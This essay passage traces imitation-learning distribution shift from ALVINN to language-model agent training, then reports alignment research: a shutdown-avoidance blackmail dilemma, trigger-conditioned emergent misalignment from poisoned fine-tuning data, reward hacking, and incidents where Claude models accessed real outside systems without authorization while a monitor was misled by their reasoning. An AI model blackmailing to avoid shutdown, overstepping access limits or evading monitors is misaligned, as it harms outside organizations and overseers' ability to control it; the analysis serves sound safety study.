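A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. ALVINN's feedback unit was a small version of the same loop. An agent built on a language model also runs programs and reads files, and the results are added to its input. Its actions therefore determine much of its later input, just as steering a van determines what its camera sees next.

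Developers often train language-model agents by behaviour cloning, which they usually call supervised fine-tuning. A stronger model, the teacher, completes many tasks, and a smaller student learns to reproduce the transcripts. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) cites Pomerleau's 1988 paper for the method. Developers often discard the failed runs, so the remaining transcripts resemble recordings of a careful driver who stays in the middle of the lane. The student doesn't have to continue from its own mistakes until someone uses it.

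### Correcting the student's own work

*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) gives a worst-case error for language models trained only on a teacher's text. This error grows with the square of the text's length, as in Ross and Bagnell's bound for driving. The more favourable theory for learners that use the log-loss could apply only if the student can represent the teacher's policy, which a student with a fraction of the teacher's parameters probably can't do.

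Lauffer and colleagues measured this drift in agents that fix software bugs. They ran two cloned students and their teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the same ten problems and compared the histories turn by turn. The gap narrowed slightly until about turn 10, widened sharply until turn 30 and kept growing after that. Ten problems is a small sample, and a student may differ from its teacher by taking an equally good approach, but the pattern matches the theory's prediction.

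One remedy is on-policy distillation, in which the student does the writing and the teacher grades every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares cloning to watching a chess grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is more like having a coach who grades each of the beginner's own moves. If the student has written $x_{<t}$ and now writes $x_t$, the penalty is

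$$\log \pi_S(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log \pi_T(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to that token. If the student gave it a probability of 0.5 and the teacher only 0.05, the penalty is about 2.3. If they agree, it is zero.

In one example, a small model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher penalized the words that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from the text before it.

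Thinking Machines reprints results from the developers of the Qwen models on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. A cloned student scored 55.0%. Starting from that student, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% with 1,800. Both methods train on the student's own work, so the difference between them mainly reflects distillation's more detailed feedback. Comparing distillation with further cloning is more relevant to distribution shift. In Thinking Machines' own experiment, a student cloned from 400,000 examples scored 60%, and on-policy distillation on about 77,000 prompts raised its score to 70%. The researchers extrapolated from earlier progress to estimate that cloning would need about two million examples to reach 70%.

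On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities, which closed models do not provide. A weak student may also get stuck so early that the teacher has little useful work to grade. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) therefore returned to DAgger in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, gradually shifting control from the teacher to the student.

The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters and trained on bugs from real software projects, using a teacher with 30 billion parameters. The table gives the share of tasks each student solved out of 466 from SWE-bench Verified, another collection of real bugs.

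| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None on these tasks | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The gains over cloning are about 20 and 30 tasks, which is modest evidence, but a second measurement supports the explanation. Li and colleagues compared the smaller student's choices with the teacher's in situations the student had reached itself. The difference shrank at first under both methods, but it then grew by about a quarter during cloning, while it stayed small with DAgger-style training.

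The teacher's turns helped most at the start, much as occasional help from the expert freed Mario from obstacles. After about 3,000 training examples, the smaller student solved 20% of 100 tasks, compared with 13% when trained with on-policy distillation.

Lauffer and colleagues let the student begin each task, then handed it to the teacher at a random turn. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the teacher took over, found it and fixed it. The researchers kept only runs whose fixes passed the project's tests. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on about 960 of these runs and 2,000 ordinary transcripts raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 31.2% to 40.0%. Training it on 3,000 ordinary transcripts instead raised the score to 36.0%.

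The gain depended on training the student only on the teacher's part of each run. Including the student's part lowered the score to 31.8%, though doing so made no difference for a smaller student. DAVE's engineers had a similar problem in 2004, when they treated the network's own steering as correct unless someone objected.

Keeping only the runs that passed the tests was not enough either, because some of them contained long loops in which the agent read files over and over. Only 8.5% of the smaller student's runs had such loops, but leaving those runs in lowered its score on a related benchmark from 17% to 11%, below the 13.3% it had scored before the extra training.

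### When the teacher is lost too

All these methods assume that the teacher knows how to continue from the student's mistakes. *Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by giving teachers unfinished student solutions to competition mathematics problems.

| Share of the student's solution already written | Qwen3-4B as teacher | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as teacher |
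| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.0% correct | 46.6% correct |
| Half | 28.9% | 37.1% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 36.5% |

The student's text may contain errors and unfamiliar phrasing, so the teacher can be as far outside its training distribution as a cloned student is after a wrong turn. Part of the drop may instead come from a longer input or a harder starting point. Zhang and colleagues could not separate these effects from that of the student's text because they did not have the teachers continue their own half-finished solutions.

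The researchers then trained the teachers to continue from student solutions, rewarding correct final answers. Qwen3-4B's accuracy from the halfway point rose to 49.9%, but its accuracy when starting from the beginning fell by 6.6 points. Students of the retrained teachers scored 0.8 to 3.8 points higher than students of the original ones. In the two pairings where the researchers tested it, the same amount of extra practice on whole problems helped less. Teachers, like students, benefited from practice in the student's situations, but this practice required known correct answers.

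### Varied training and stated reasons

On-policy correction adds to the training data only the situations that the student's own actions lead to. To add others, developers have to vary the training tasks, as Pomerleau varied his images with structured noise.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how training affected the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas. In one test, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well. This reduced its misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the model's ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

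Training was more efficient on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice, even though these looked much less like the test. Three million tokens of this advice achieved as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model trained on the advice also did better in a broader assessment. Training on demonstrations close to the test, like collecting more miles of the same highway, had improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in that kind of broader assessment.

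The closest counterpart to structured noise was changing the context around each request. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had been chats without tools, whereas the dilemmas required the model to use them. The researchers added descriptions of tools that the requests did not call for and varied the opening instructions, but left the requests unchanged. Misbehaviour in the dilemmas then fell substantially. Sonnet 4 had also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, so its good behaviour had depended partly on the name.

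These experiments are good evidence that variety helps, but they do not isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the answers with reasons may have been better in other ways. A final revision brought each answer in the advice data closer to the constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without that revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) separated explanation from demonstration more cleanly by training models on documents about the intended behaviour before fine-tuning, a step they call model spec midtraining. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on the documents. Explanations can therefore influence which goal a model learns when demonstrations fit two goals equally well, whereas Pomerleau had no way to tell ALVINN that the lane lines mattered and the grass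 didn't.

### Instructions that became triggers

Models have learned new cues from other remedies. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a language model to write insecure code could make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, examined three proposed remedies:

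- mixing the bad examples with many good ones
- training on good examples afterwards
- adding an instruction to the bad examples that presents the behaviour as acceptable, then leaving it out when the model is in use (an inoculation prompt)

All three remedies could make models look well behaved on the usual test questions, but the misbehaviour returned when a question resembled the bad training data. When 20% of the training mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. This rose to 22.3% when the instructions asked for the answers in the form of Python code.

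In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip.

Adding good data failed here because a large language model has enough capacity to behave badly near one cue and well everywhere else, which fits both the original data and the added data. ALVINN had only four hidden units, which largely ruled out this kind of failure.

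The inoculation prompts introduced a new problem by giving the model a new cue for misbehaviour. The developers intended the model to misbehave only when the instruction was present, but similar harmless instructions also triggered the behaviour, as did some with the opposite meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that an instruction triggers more of the suppressed behaviour when the model's internal activity is closer to its activity under the original instruction, and that similarity in wording alone is a weaker predictor. Pomerleau's smeared lane line was also a by-product of a remedy, but it was absent on real roads, whereas users may type something close to a training instruction at any time.

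The experiments were deliberately artificial, and the remedies reduced misbehaviour overall. Dubiński and colleagues found that the triggers generally weakened when the model was trained on its own outputs or on examples that included written reasoning, but neither method removed them.

### When the simulation was real

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations during cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth incident. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information in a fictional scenario. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

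Anthropic first called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning often described the real internet as simulated. Anthropic revised that view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

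The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Investigators showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that this may bias its models towards concluding that they are in one. If so, the model's assumption that it was in a simulation was like the roadside grass cue, in that it was reliable in training but wrong in this incident.

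Missing the signs that a system is real does not fully explain the model's behaviour. When the investigators replayed one decision with clearer signs, the share of replays in which the model's reasoning included the possibility that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. An unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the planned action, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

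Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company in its reasoning. It still treated the company as part of the exercise, and therefore as a permitted target, because it could reach the company's system and the name nearly matched that of the fictional target. In replays, a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate at which it acted against the system from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition stopped it entirely.

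The models' own earlier actions seem to have added to the problem. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came last in the input, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. This looks like distribution shift caused by the model's own actions and resembles the behavior of the driving networks that repeated their last action, though the replays do not show what in training produced it.

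Goal misgeneralization fits less well. The models remained competent for hours while doing something their developers did not want, but their instructions told them to retrieve the hidden information. The internal research model involved in one incident also gave up readily, which an agent determined to get the information by any means would not do. When the investigators offered it a legitimate way to end the task, it did so in every replay soon after its intended target had shut down. Goal misgeneralization also requires a correct training signal. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating on flawed training tasks, explains much of the difference between its models in similar simulated tests. If reward hacking also contributed to the incidents, the reward was partly wrong.

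The account best supports a trusted cue that failed under unfamiliar conditions, combined with a tendency to carry on. It cannot establish what any model believed. The four incidents comprised only seven runs, and Anthropic, which was investigating its own models, found no single root cause. Its conclusions rely partly on the models' explanations of themselves and on gradings by other models. (Anthropic has also given the outside evaluator METR access for an independent investigation.)

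Recreating the situation safely has a basic limitation, because a model may treat the simulation as fake. In simulated versions, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. In all the harmful runs, the model's reasoning correctly treated the situation as fake in some way.

The biased reasoning also misled an automated monitor. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the incident when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, but about half when the reasoning was removed. Similarly, Pomerleau's simplest detector could not recognize a wrong answer that looked confident.

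### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

Pomerleau could simulate the van at any position on the road and calculate the arc that led back. Language-model agents have something fairly close to this when they work on mathematics problems with an answer key or software with tests, although the loops that Lauffer and colleagues found show that a successful attempt can still be a bad training example.

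A supervisor may not know the right next step for much of what a capable agent might do. Thinking Machines calls its penalty "unhackable", but only in the sense that a low penalty means behaviour the teacher would favour. If the teacher misses something, the student learns to miss it too. An agent more capable than its teacher could learn to replace a good action with a worse one.

A lane also has a centre, so Pomerleau could measure how far ALVINN strayed from it. An intended goal often has no such reference point. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed even about what it means for a model to hold a belief. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the right action depended on who had given permission, which the model could not determine by examining the target.

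Practice is also harder to arrange. An agent that learns from its own mistakes can harm outsiders, so developers have good reason to train it in simulations. But those simulations make "this is a simulation" a reliable cue during training, so the safety precaution may have helped create the shortcut.

Developers can still build cases in which they know the right action. Anthropic takes an ordinary training task, makes it impossible to complete legitimately, and rewards the model only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Another version, developed from the same partly trained model with a broader set of these tasks, averaged about 2.8.

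Such tasks are the closest equivalent to recovery examples, but they cover only the situations developers think to build. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.
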